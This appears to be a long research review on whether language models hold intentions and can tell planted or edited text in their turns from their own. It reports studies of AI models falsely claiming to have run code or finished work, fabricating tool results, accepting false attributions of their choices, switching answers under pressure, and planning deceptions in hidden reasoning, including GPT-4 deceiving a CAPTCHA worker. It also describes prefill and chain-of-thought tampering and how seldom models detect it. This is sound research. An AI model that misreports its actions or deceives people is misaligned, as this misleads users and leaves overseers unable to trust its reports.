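A tendency fixed by the prompt is present in every run from that prompt, whereas a choice made in a particular run could have gone differently. Runs differ because the software draws different tokens, so such a choice can exist only once the model has produced tokens that settle it. Those tokens may be in the visible answer, in the first few words of a command, or in hidden reasoning.

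Hidden reasoning therefore matters a great deal for an agent. Suppose the agent that deleted the settings file had first reasoned privately that the file was a duplicate, but might have decided to keep it in another run. It then made a decision specific to this run before it issued the command. A later answer can draw on the reasoning if the software keeps it, but otherwise the transcript contains the command without the decision behind it.

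An intention doesn't have to be a choice of this kind. Someone who orders the same coffee every morning still intends to order it, even though the order is predictable. Claude's plan for "rabbit" was also fixed by the prompt, because the researchers always took the most probable token. Deferred commitment is an objection to the claim that a model picked one option over another in this run, but not to the claim that it had a prior intention.

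Chance can also produce an action that wasn't the model's most probable one. In another experiment, Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. A false answer could be sampled even when the model gave the true one a higher probability. The sampling settings ruled out the false answer for most questions, but about a fifth of the sampled answers to the rest were false.

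The programmer could check for this by rerunning the agent many times from just before the delete command. If it deletes the file in 3 runs out of 100, the deletion was mostly chance, and the agent's claim that it planned to delete the file is probably false. If it deletes the file in 95 runs, its state strongly favoured deletion. But a habit of deleting files with "old" in the name would give the same result, so the reruns can't show what the state represented.

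### When is "intention" the right word?

To justify the word "intention", researchers would need to find a state that exists before the action and represents that specific action. Changing the state should change the action, and preferably the steps leading up to it. Reading a decision from the activations isn't enough, even before the model writes any reasoning. If the claim is about a choice made in a particular run, the state must also differ from the state in runs where the model acted differently.

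The experiments on "rabbit" and "accountant" meet most of this standard, but they concern words a short distance ahead. None of these studies traces an intention behind an agent's command. G. and Lindsey say they didn't test their models in complex agentic settings, where a model's own text alternates with files and tool output.

A sceptic can accept these results but reply that they show only dispositions, meaning facts about what a model is likely to produce. The "green" feature is active wherever the word "green" appears, and Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features also seem to represent only a particular word, whether or not the model is planning to use it. So the feature itself doesn't show whether "rabbit" is a goal or just a word that the model associates with the first line. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong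 evidence that models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It adds that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, it doesn't follow that the model means them to.

The "rabbit" experiments give a partial answer. An association with the first line alone would explain why the model ends with "rabbit", but it would less easily explain why the model builds a comparison that leads to that word. Because the feature also affects the words before "rabbit", it works like a goal, at least for the length of a line.

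Another sceptical argument concerns where goals come from. Shkolnikov reserves "agency" for behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and he knows of no experiment that has established this for a model. The prompt, the training data or the software around the model can always account for the objective. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses an example from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, and then deceived the worker. The people running the test supplied the goal of solving the CAPTCHA, but the deception emerged along the way.

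The origin of a goal doesn't determine whether the model had an intention. An employee who books a flight because the boss asked for one still intends to book it, and can truthfully say so. The origin matters more for deciding who is responsible and for predicting whether the model would pursue the same goal elsewhere.

Some philosophers would require much less of a model before crediting it with intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that anyone who takes this view at all seriously should become more confident that models have intentions. Its evidence is that models can use new names to refer to things, and that this ability is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them than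 by describing their internal workings.

Hangman is a difficult case for interpretationism. Someone watching the model host the first few turns of a single game would explain its replies by saying that it has a word in mind, but not if they also saw it accept several different words in copies of the same conversation. An interpretationist can count the model's replies in those copies as part of its behaviour, and so correctly conclude that it had no word in mind. But a user who asks about one deleted file has seen only one conversation and can't make that comparison.

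## Does a model notice when an action it did not choose is presented as its own?

Anyone who controls the conversation can repeat the card trick on a language model, either by rewriting what the model appears to have said or by telling it that it made a different choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) first tried a swap on people, then tried the second method on fifteen models doing the same task.

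To train their models, AI companies have annotators read a message and two possible replies, then pick the better reply. Wu recruited 50 people online and had them each judge 20 such pairs. Four times per person, the page that asked for a reason showed the rejected reply under a heading that labeled it as their choice. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%, close to the 87% missed in the original experiment with faces.

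One participant chose a reply that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed a reply stating that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Most people who missed a swap did not go this far. Only 21% of the reasons drew on the reply on the page. Another 34.5% drew on the reply the person had really chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Wu takes the 34.5% as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler explanation is that these people wrote from memory and hardly looked at the page. They would then have overlooked the swap without accepting it. Nine people described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not objected to any of their own swaps.

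### Telling a model that it chose the other reply

Wu gave 200 pairs of replies to fifteen models from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model picked a reply and explained its choice. The next message said it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

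In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the user in 99 of 100 cases. In the remaining case, it had first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the user said the model had chosen A, it described the same response as "focused, clear, and relevant".

Most of the models did much better than the people, but they had the advantage that their first answer was still in the transcript, along with a paragraph of reasons. A person holding a note of which face they had picked would also catch nearly every swap. So would anyone else who read the note, so catching a swap doesn't show that the model has any memory of choosing.

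Wu therefore ran a version in which the first answer was a label with no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the wrong choice rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one. Six models detected nearly every false attribution with or without reasons.

The label was still in the transcript, so DeepSeek-R1 could have checked it. The missing text was a paragraph of argument that contradicted the user. Wu concludes that some models compare the user's claim with their own earlier words, while others reread the two replies. Neither method requires access to the earlier choice. A model that rereads both replies and finds B better will object to "you preferred A" whether or not it ever chose B. We would therefore expect text lookup alone to produce high detection rates when an accurate transcript is in view.

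A label can also determine whether a model treats an answer as its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model that could see its earlier answer tended to stick to it. This effect disappeared when the researchers credited the visible answer to another model. The tested model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the earlier answer was hidden.

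### Giving in to pressure

In another condition, the user correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, then said that the other one was much better and that the model should reconsider. For the thirteen models on which Wu has clean data, the median rate of switching was 91.4%. Models that had firmly corrected a user who calmly misstated their choice usually abandoned that choice when the user disagreed with it.

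This is a different failure, because nobody has misinformed the model about its past. A model that switches from B to A may have accurate information that it chose B, and its reasons for A may be fair reasons for its new answer. It gives a false account of itself only if it then claims that it preferred A all along, as did the students who misremembered their old opinions on busing.

The two failures are harder to separate in practice than in the design. The statement "Great, so you preferred Response A" and the request to explain A's strengths both encourage an agreeable model to go along, so some of the acceptances in the calm condition may be politeness. Wu's control condition used the same wording with the correct choice, which rules out an effect of being asked again but not politeness.

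Wu also reports that models accepted the wrong choice more often when their first preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it differed from the human annotators' choice, and a model can have a strong preference that differs from theirs.

In a last experiment, Wu trained reward models, which learn from people's choices to score replies, on data with some of the choices deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The margin by which the smaller model favoured the better reply halved once about 16% of the choices were reversed, while the larger model's margin halved at 33%. Unnoticed errors could therefore do damage that barely shows in the usual accuracy figure. The experiment did not measure how many choices are wrong in real training data, where nobody normally swaps the replies.

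### Replacing a word while the model writes

Wu's models had an accurate record to consult, but Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, corrupted the record while the model was still writing it. Whenever a model produced the word "the", software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", before the model computed its next token. Nineteen open models each answered 100 simple factual questions 101 times, with a different substitute word each time, for 10,100 trials per model.

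Cetoli measured each model's surprisal on the text after a replacement. The surprisal of a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so improbable tokens score high. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was higher than in an undisturbed answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means the tokens were typically about 1.7 times less probable.

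Three of the tested models then judged all the replies by majority vote. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies said that a word was out of place, and 62% to 97% became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been switched.

Models that commented on the odd word usually gave some other explanation. After the software inserted "rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B said it had meant to say "That's all!" and added "My mistake!" Qwen2.5-14B blamed "doormat" on a typo in the user's question, which did not contain the word. Gemma 3 27B falsely reported an intention, explaining "scarf" with "I was trying to be playful".

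The rise in surprisal doesn't show that the models recognized the interference. Anyone who reads "There are 7 days in a week. Rowboat." will be less sure what comes next, whoever wrote it. The models with the largest rise also didn't comment the most. Surprisal rose three times as much in gpt-oss-20B as in Qwen2.5-14B, but gpt-oss-20B remarked on the odd word in only 13% of replies, compared with 46% for Qwen2.5-14B.

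The test behind the 0.1% figure was also slightly harsh. Typos and jokes are much more common in ordinary text than software that replaces people's words mid-sentence, so a typo is a sensible guess for a reader who sees only the text. The software also kept replacing words in the models' comments, which made it harder for them to say what was wrong. But some replies that counted as aware barely qualify. One proposed only that "hammock should be replaced with Sunday", which corrects the list of days without suggesting that anyone had tampered with it. Cetoli tested only models that fit on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card, so stronger models may do better.

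### Recognizing a prefill

The best evidence that models can sometimes disown text they did not write comes from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), some of them at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers used low-stakes questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written its side of the conversation.

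Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of these prefills, depending on where the planted text stood, and never disowned text that it had written. Disowning a text was therefore strong evidence of tampering in this test. But because Opus 4.5 also claimed 65% to 91% of the planted texts, its claim to have written a text raises the odds that it did by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.5. Accepting a photograph in the face experiment was about equally informative.

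More helpful prompting substantially raised the detection rate. In the most favourable setup, Opus 4.5 recognized 95% of the planted reasoning. But warning models about prefills in advance also made them disown more of their own text.

A model can also reject the planted position and return to its usual answer. Across models and conditions, doing this was almost unrelated to recognizing the prefill (a correlation of 0.08). When the planted text was the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 disowned it but still followed it in 28% of trials, and returned to its usual answer without disowning it in 12%. When the planted text was an earlier turn, these rates were 4% and 28%.

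These results make sense if a model reverts because of what it prefers now. A model that reliably favours indie games will tend to return to them, whoever wrote the praise of blockbusters. Whether a model disowned the text depended more on style. When a different model rephrased the planted reasoning, Anthropic's models disowned it much more often but were not consistently more likely to revert. So we can't infer that an agent recognized a plan as somebody else's because it abandoned the plan halfway through, or that the plan was its own because it carried on.

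Longer transcripts gave models other clues about authorship. Wang and colleagues showed them records of agents trying to fix software bugs, some by the model itself and some by others. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim the successful attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 said almost none of the attempts were its own, and rejected most of its own successes. In one batch, the researchers' software had accidentally left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it hadn't written the messages, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them. Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own bug fixes from others' but close to chance on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

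Models almost never pointed out unprompted that a turn was not their own. When the researchers replaced a turn in a conversation and asked the model to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever objected. In one such conversation, the researchers inserted a boast about identity theft and phone cloning, and Opus 4.5 replied that these "are not things I would actually say". Any reader familiar with Claude could have told that from the words alone.

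This suggests that the programmer's agent may not notice a delete command planted in its turn. A one-line command has hardly any style and may look like something the agent would do, so few of the cues that helped Opus 4.5 would be present.

### Edited reasoning

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that four open reasoning models were usually only a little better than chance at detecting whether their chains of thought had been altered, even though a chain of thought is long and a model usually writes it just before the answer. The models worked on questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. The researchers altered half of the chains of thought, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and told the models that this might have happened. Even when the researchers deleted the whole second half of the reasoning, most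 results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than chance. In early tests without a warning, the models performed at chance.

Napa and colleagues then gave each model another model's reasoning on the same problem, with or without alterations. If models had privileged access to how they reason, they should have caught more changes to their own reasoning than to the other model's. They did not, and two of the four did slightly better with the other model's reasoning, though no difference was statistically significant.

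The models were also poor at finding an alteration when the researchers told them there was one. They located a paraphrased or deleted step less than 10% of the time. They found an inserted irrelevant step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but such a step would stand out in anyone's reasoning. When the researchers inserted a step that was on topic but didn't follow, the models did much worse than chance.

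Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models because the developers don't let outsiders edit the chain of thought. They mention informal tests from 2025 by Cywiński and colleagues, in which models seldom flagged edits but were more likely to notice ones that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. Models may therefore be more likely to notice an edit that changes what an agent does than these averages suggest.

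### Claiming actions that never happened

A model can also make the reverse error and report an action that nobody took. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Transluce, April 2025) describes this error in OpenAI's o3. The model could not run code in these tests, but it often claimed that it had, and it invented further details to defend the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation, it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. Transluce suggested that one cause was the removal of earlier reasoning between turns, which also left Gemini without its word in Hangman.

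Newer models still make such claims. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed 886 everyday coding sessions with a near-final version of its Mythos 5 model and found 16 instances in which the model claimed to have finished or verified work when it had not. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sent an email saying a handbook was attached when it was not. Another agent said it could see a reservation page, though it had never taken the snapshot needed to see it. It then created two calendar events with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status.

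The surrounding software is sometimes part of the cause. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) checked the runs of 13 mostly older models that used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the model reported results from a tool although no tool had run. This happened mainly because a model could write a command and a final answer in the same response. The software then accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the command.

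Like the patients who deny their paralysis, the model reports an action that it attempted but that never happened. But if it gives a temperature, the figure can't have come from the command, because the model wrote it before any result could arrive. People can also believe such answers. Three annotators marked a set of runs with only a description of the task to judge by, and in eight of those runs the majority accepted a plausible result that the model had described without using a tool.

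In other cases the tool runs but returns nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as an account balance, and made every lookup fail. When the tool returned an error, the model always reported the failure. When the tool indicated success but returned a missing, corrupted or outdated value, the model often gave an answer anyway. Across all kinds of failure, 14.1% of its responses were dishonest by the researchers' definition, which covers unsupported values and false excuses for not giving one. The rate was 45.3% when the tool had blacked out the value. That figure overstates how often the model invented a value, because the researchers also counted responses that repeated the unusable text as if it were the answer.

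The remedy tested was to add one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or had failed. Dishonest responses fell to 0.87%, and the stated status was correct more than 99% of the time. This suggests that the model could usually tell when a retrieval had failed, even though without the extra sentence it often answered as if the retrieval had worked.

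*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found a similar pattern with four agents working on real files and databases. Across 2,100 runs with faulty tools, the agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26% of their runs, depending on the agent. Fabrication was most common, at up to 38%, when tools returned partial data. When tools refused outright, the agents mostly admitted failure. The fabrication rate rose by 8.3 percentage points when the agents were prevented from reasoning in writing first.

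Whether these false claims are lies or confabulations depends on what the model represented when it made them. In some cases, the model's reasoning suggests a lie. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini code and insisted that it work through the algorithm exactly as written. They report that when given such difficult requests, reasoning models often plan a deception in their chain of thought, then claim to have followed the instructions. OpenAI lists as misbehaviour a similar case in which GPT-5.6 decided to describe an equation in a research draft as computed and verified.

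Other claims are hard to explain as lies because they serve no purpose. One user reported that o3 claimed to have needed a weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. The user would have been happier with the truth. A person reading the same documents might well have needed a weekend, so o3 more likely continued the conversation as a human colleague would have.

Training may blur the line between confabulation and deception. Halstead and Westover argue that if a grading system can't see how a model reached its answers, it may reward a convincing claim to have followed the instructions as highly as a true one. A model could learn to make such claims whenever they fit the request, without first representing what it had done. Its false reports would then be confabulations, even if training had favoured them because they deceived the grader.

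## Can a model consult an intention it held earlier?

When Claude Opus 4.5 disowned a planted text, it could have relied on the style of the words, as any reader could. Lindsey tested whether a model's judgement ever depends on the model's state just before the disputed words appeared, which a reader can't access.

Suppose a model's whole turn is the word "bread", and the user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model could recompute, using the text before "bread" to work out what it would say next and checking whether "bread" is likely. Or it could recall, reading a stored trace of what it was about to say when "bread" appeared. The two methods normally give the same answer, because the same model given the same text tends towards the same word. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the trace and leave the text alone.

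The difference between recalling an intention and recomputing it is one of degree, since recomputing also relies on cached keys and values. Cached entries from the lowest layers mostly reflect the words themselves, while those from higher layers reflect more of how the model interpreted the words and what it was going to say next. A model recalls an intention to the extent that it uses entries that already encode the upcoming word.

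### Injecting an intention to say "bread"

Lindsey showed Claude models a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked for the word that came to mind. He then prefilled a random word in place of the model's own answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered, correctly, that it had not.

He then repeated the test with concept injection. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before a model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Because the model was about to talk about bread, the pattern is a reasonable stand-in for an intention to say the word. He added this pattern to the activations on the sentence's tokens, which came before the prefilled answer. The text stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now accepted "bread" as intended.

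In their card trick, Johansson and colleagues changed the outcome after people had made their choices. Lindsey did the reverse, keeping the outcome and changing the trace of the choice.

He ran the test on 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word. The measure was the apology rate, the share of trials in which the model called the word an accident, as judged by another model from the first 20 tokens of the reply. Three checks narrow down what the injection did:

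- Lindsey injected a random other word as a control, in case any disturbance makes a model more accepting. Opus 4.1 still apologized less when the injected word matched the prefilled one.
- He moved the matching pattern to the user's follow-up question, after the prefill. This did not have a similar effect, so it isn't enough for "bread" to be active somewhere in the conversation.
- He had the model copy out the sentence under the same kind of injection, to make sure that the pattern had not simply overwritten it. At moderate strengths and in a certain range of layers, Opus 4.1 could copy the sentence and also name the injected word when asked what it was thinking of.

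The injection worked only in some layers of Opus 4.1, and it worked best slightly more than halfway through the model. Lindsey's other tests of introspection in this model, including whether it detects an injected thought, worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Injecting at that depth had no effect on whether the model accepted the prefilled word.

Lindsey also compared nine released Claude models, along with variants trained to avoid refusals. For each, he took the largest drop in apologies at any layer and injection strength, measured against whichever baseline had fewer apologies. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many others showed smaller ones. The small drops are weak evidence. With 50 trials, a rate of 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the largest of many noisy differences will usually be above zero even if the injection does nothing.

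### A true dependence and an invented reason

When Opus 4.1 accepted "bread", it explained why the word had come to mind. The explanation can't have been right, because the word was a random choice and the thought of it came from the injection. Lindsey calls these explanations confabulations. In one of his two published examples, the explanation was plausible and the model stood by it. In the "bread" example, the explanation was so strange that the model backed away from its claim. Lindsey didn't count such a retreat as an apology, and a measure that did would give a smaller effect.

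With the text held constant, the model's "yes" or "no" changed when its earlier state changed, as a grounded report requires. But in the same reply, the model made up a reason afterwards to fit that word, much as the split-brain patient made up a reason for pointing at a shovel.

The "yes" was also false, since the model had not produced the word. A report can depend on an earlier inclination and still be wrong about who acted. Suppose the programmer's agent says that it meant to delete the settings file because the file was a duplicate. The claim that it meant to might give some information about its state before the command, but Lindsey's experiment gives no reason to think that the stated reason does.

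### How the check might work

Lindsey speculates that certain attention heads compare what the model was going to say with what appears in its turn, but did not trace the heads involved. The query would represent the word that appeared, and the key would represent the word the model had been about to produce. A poor match would suggest an accident. A model could plausibly learn such a check in training, because knowing how predictable a text has been so far helps predict the rest. The check would also help models trained to resist prefills.

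The difference between layers complicates the idea that the check reads the model's actual intention. With the same prompt and the pattern on the same tokens, injecting it two-thirds of the way through the model's layers worked best for getting Opus 4.1 to name the injected word as the one on its mind. If the ownership judgement depended on whatever drives that answer, this injection should also have made the model accept the word when it was prefilled, but it didn't.

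A likely explanation is that the checking heads are in the middle layers, so an injection above them can't change what they read. They would then be reading an early version of the answer rather than the later state that determines it. The two presumably agree most of the time, but if the later layers changed the answer, the check would miss it.

Such a check may not count as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that changing behaviour by changing a representation shows that the representation has effects, not that the model has introspective access to it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect interventions reliably without representing anything about its own states. A head that signals a mismatch between a word and a prediction may be just as simple.

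That is acceptable to the programmer, because a simple mismatch signal is still evidence of what the agent was inclined to do. A more serious limit is that the signal might register that a delete command was unexpected, but it could not show what the agent had been trying to achieve.

### Swapping the cached question

G. and Lindsey tested recall differently, using Llama-3.1-70B. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer a question, check its answer for signs that they had, and finish with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

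The researchers reused the paired prompts from their work on topic choice, such as the open question about a food and the request to describe haggis. The two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens, so they could replace the cached keys and values of one question with those of the other while leaving the answer's own cached states unchanged.

To induce a false alarm, the researchers let the model answer the open question freely. If it wrote about pizza, for example, it would normally report, correctly, that there was no prefill. But when they swapped in the cached states of the haggis question, the model reported a prefill. In each of the eight domains, the swap caused a false alarm for at least one choice of timing.

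To suppress a correct detection, the researchers prefilled the answer to the open question with "Haggis is", which the model normally flagged as prefilled. They then swapped in the haggis question so that the cached states matched the prefill. This suppressed detection in all five domains they tested, which were those where short prefills reliably triggered it. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

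The same kind of swap could push the verdict either way, so it doesn't simply make the model more suspicious or more trusting. The swap still worked when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. So the model compared the answer with the cached question only when it needed a verdict, and had not already reached one while writing.

The eight-of-eight result overstates how consistent the false alarms are, because the researchers could try several timings in each domain. When they made the swap at the first token of the answer, it produced a false alarm in only five domains. This may be because a model with the haggis question in its cache from the start tends to write about haggis, leaving no mismatch to detect.

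The model's written analysis doesn't reliably show what determined the verdict. It had instructions to look for unnatural phrasing and abrupt changes of style. In one published transcript with no swap, it justified a "prefilled" verdict by writing that the first sentence of its answer was more poetic than usual. But a late swap reverses the verdict without changing a word of the answer, so style can't explain the reversal.

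### Recognition that the verdict does not use

G. and Lindsey also found that models respond differently to their own text without being asked about it. They gave five models the same 20 questions, then had each model read all the answers. Every model was less uncertain about what came next in its own answers than in any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of surprisal based on natural logarithms) in those with about 70 billion. Llama's base model did not show this difference.

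Part of the explanation is that models keep track of how surprising the incoming text is. Let *H* be the model's uncertainty before a token arrives, meaning the surprisal it should expect on average, *S* the surprisal of the token that does arrive, and *H*′ the uncertainty afterwards. G. and Lindsey found that

(*H*′ − *H*) / *H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*) / *H* + *β*

The sensitivity *a*, which measures how much an unexpectedly surprising token raises the model's uncertainty about the next token, was similar for chat and ordinary web text. But *β* was strongly negative only in chat, meaning that in chat the model became more certain even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. Steering the model's internal representation of surprise up or down moved its uncertainty in the same direction, so the representation is one of the causes of that uncertainty.

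The model seems to use something other than the surprise signal to decide whether someone has prefilled its answer. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the cache swap into the part that lay along the patterns for surprise and uncertainty and the part that did not. Adding only the surprise part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest had the full effect of the swap.

This is good evidence that the swap changes the verdict by another route, though the model may also represent surprise in ways the researchers didn't identify. It would help explain why the models in Cetoli's experiment became less certain after a replaced word but almost never said that anyone had replaced it. People's pupils likewise widened at swapped pictures they did not report.

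### Did the swap change the intention or the question?

G. and Lindsey interpret their result as the model storing its intent in the user's turn and comparing its answer with that intent. But the states they swapped in came from a different question. After the swap, the later parts of the model have access to something close to a conversation in which the user asked about haggis and the answer was about pizza. Anyone reading that conversation would suspect that something was wrong with the answer, but wouldn't suspect "Haggis is" as the start of a reply to "Describe haggis".

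A model that stored no intention and judged each answer by whether it suited the question would therefore give the same verdicts. One control is to edit the visible text instead, showing the model the pizza answer under the haggis question and asking for a verdict. If this produced false alarms equally often, the cache swap would be weak evidence about intentions. Another control is to swap in a differently worded open question about food, which should not change the verdict if only the question's meaning matters.

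This objection applies less to Lindsey's "bread" experiment, because he added one concept to the original sentence rather than replacing all of it. But he added it on the sentence's tokens, so the model may have interpreted the sentence as having something to do with bread, which would make "bread" a sensible response. A model that recomputed its answer from this altered interpretation would say that it had meant the word.

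The copying check doesn't rule this out. Lindsey suggests that copying may rely on attention heads in early layers, while later heads retrieve what the model is "thinking". A model could then copy every word of a sentence correctly while a later layer misrepresented what the sentence was about. Injecting the pattern after the prefill doesn't work, but that doesn't settle the question either, because by then the pattern can no longer change how the model interprets the sentence.

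So far, the two explanations predict the same results. They disagree only about the experiment in the last row, which neither paper reports.

| What the researcher changes | If the model recalls an intention | If the model recomputes from its interpretation of the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "bread" to the sentence before a prefilled "bread" | Accepts the word | Accepts the word | Accepts it more often |
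| Adds "bread" only after the prefill | Disowns the word | Disowns the word | No similar effect |
| Swaps in the haggis question after a free answer about pizza | Disowns the answer | Disowns the answer | False alarms in 8 of 8 domains at some timing |
| Swaps in the haggis question after a haggis prefill | Accepts the answer | Accepts the answer | Detection suppressed in 5 of 5 domains |
| Erases the model's own chosen word from its state just before it answers | Disowns the word | Accepts the word | Not tested |

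### Forged intentions and real ones

Even if the injected pattern works as an intention, it is artificial. It can fool the model only if the model checks states of this kind, so Lindsey's result is some evidence that it does. But the injected pattern may be much stronger than a natural one. Lindsey tried injection strengths from 1 to 16, and a model might respond to a strong artificial pattern but not to the fainter traces that its own processing leaves behind. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues show, by steering the cache, that a later turn can pick up a planted trace, but they also leave open whether it would pick up a natural one.

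To show that models normally consult real intentions, researchers would have to remove one. They could let a model answer with a word of its own, such as "crooked" for the painting, and check that it says it meant the word when asked. They would then erase the representation of "crooked" from its earlier states and ask again. If the model apologized for a word it had chosen, its usual "yes" must depend on that representation. If it still said yes, it was probably recomputing, or the researchers had missed part of the representation.

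Where researchers change a model's state matters as much as how they change it. In both experiments, they changed the model's states at the user's words, so they may also have changed how the model interpreted those words. A marker just before every answer opens the model's turn. This marker is the same in every conversation and does not refer to paintings or food, but the model computes the first word of its answer there. Changing only the state at this marker would alter the intention with much less risk of changing how the model interprets the question.

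A more natural test would use intentions that the model formed itself, and a positive result would be the strongest evidence of the three. Suppose a model reasons privately before answering the question about food, and settles on pizza in one run and sushi in another. Researchers could then block later tokens from attending to the reasoning, but keep the state at the point where the answer begins. They would prefill "pizza" in both runs and ask whether the model had meant it. The accessible text would be identical, so a model that inferred its intention from that text would be equally likely to say yes in both runs. A model that recalled its intention would say yes more often in the first run than in the second.

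### Newer models

Even the newest model in Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1, is now old. Singh and colleagues note that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat his work directly, because only Anthropic has access to the internals of the Claude models he tested. Later studies have approached the question in several ways, but none of those discussed here repeats the decisive step of injecting a matching concept before a prefill.

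Wang and colleagues tested newer Claude models using only their answers, and some of their results are evidence against recall. They compared planted text that argued against the model's usual preference with text that argued for it. If models checked the text against a stored intention to recommend indie games, praise of blockbusters should have been much easier to disown than praise of indie games, but it was only somewhat easier. Among the four models that detected prefills better than chance, an opposing argument significantly raised the odds of detection in three, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7. It raised the odds that a model would return to its usual answer by a factor of 6.5 to 32.4, depending on the model.

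An intention might also cover an answer's wording, and then a mismatch in style would count as a mismatch with the intention. But a model can detect style by rereading, so this result doesn't require a stored trace.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open models Lindsey's question without injecting anything. Some Qwen models distinguished prefilled answers from their own only when the content was harmful, while two Gemma models could also do so when it was harmless. When one of those Qwen models says "I didn't mean that", it may therefore be objecting to the answer's content rather than consulting any trace of what it was about to say.

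Outsiders could run the missing tests on open models. Llama-3.1-70B is a natural candidate because G. and Lindsey have already found that its verdicts depend on the cached question.

If models can recall earlier intentions, this will matter most for choices that were settled by private reasoning or a randomly sampled token, because a stored trace could hold information that a rerun from the visible text would not reproduce. But the trace has to last until someone asks about the choice. If chat software discards private reasoning between turns and rebuilds the cache from the remaining text, it also erases any information from that reasoning in the cached states of later tokens.

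## Do models know their own states, or only that something is unusual?

In the "bread" experiment, Lindsey asked about a word in the model's turn. He also asked Claude models directly about their internal states. He told them that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In the injection trials, he added the pattern for one of 50 words, such as "dust" or "secrecy", from just before the question until the end of the answer.

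An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and only then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written an out-of-place word could notice it by rereading. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then reversed its answer.

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. A "yes" therefore raises the odds of an injection by a factor of at least about six, while a "no" lowers them by only about a fifth. After an injection of "ocean", one answer read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

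Lindsey tested two mundane explanations for the model's claims of detection. An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, but injecting the same patterns did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The model might also claim a detection only because that lets it talk about the concept. When Lindsey told the model it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

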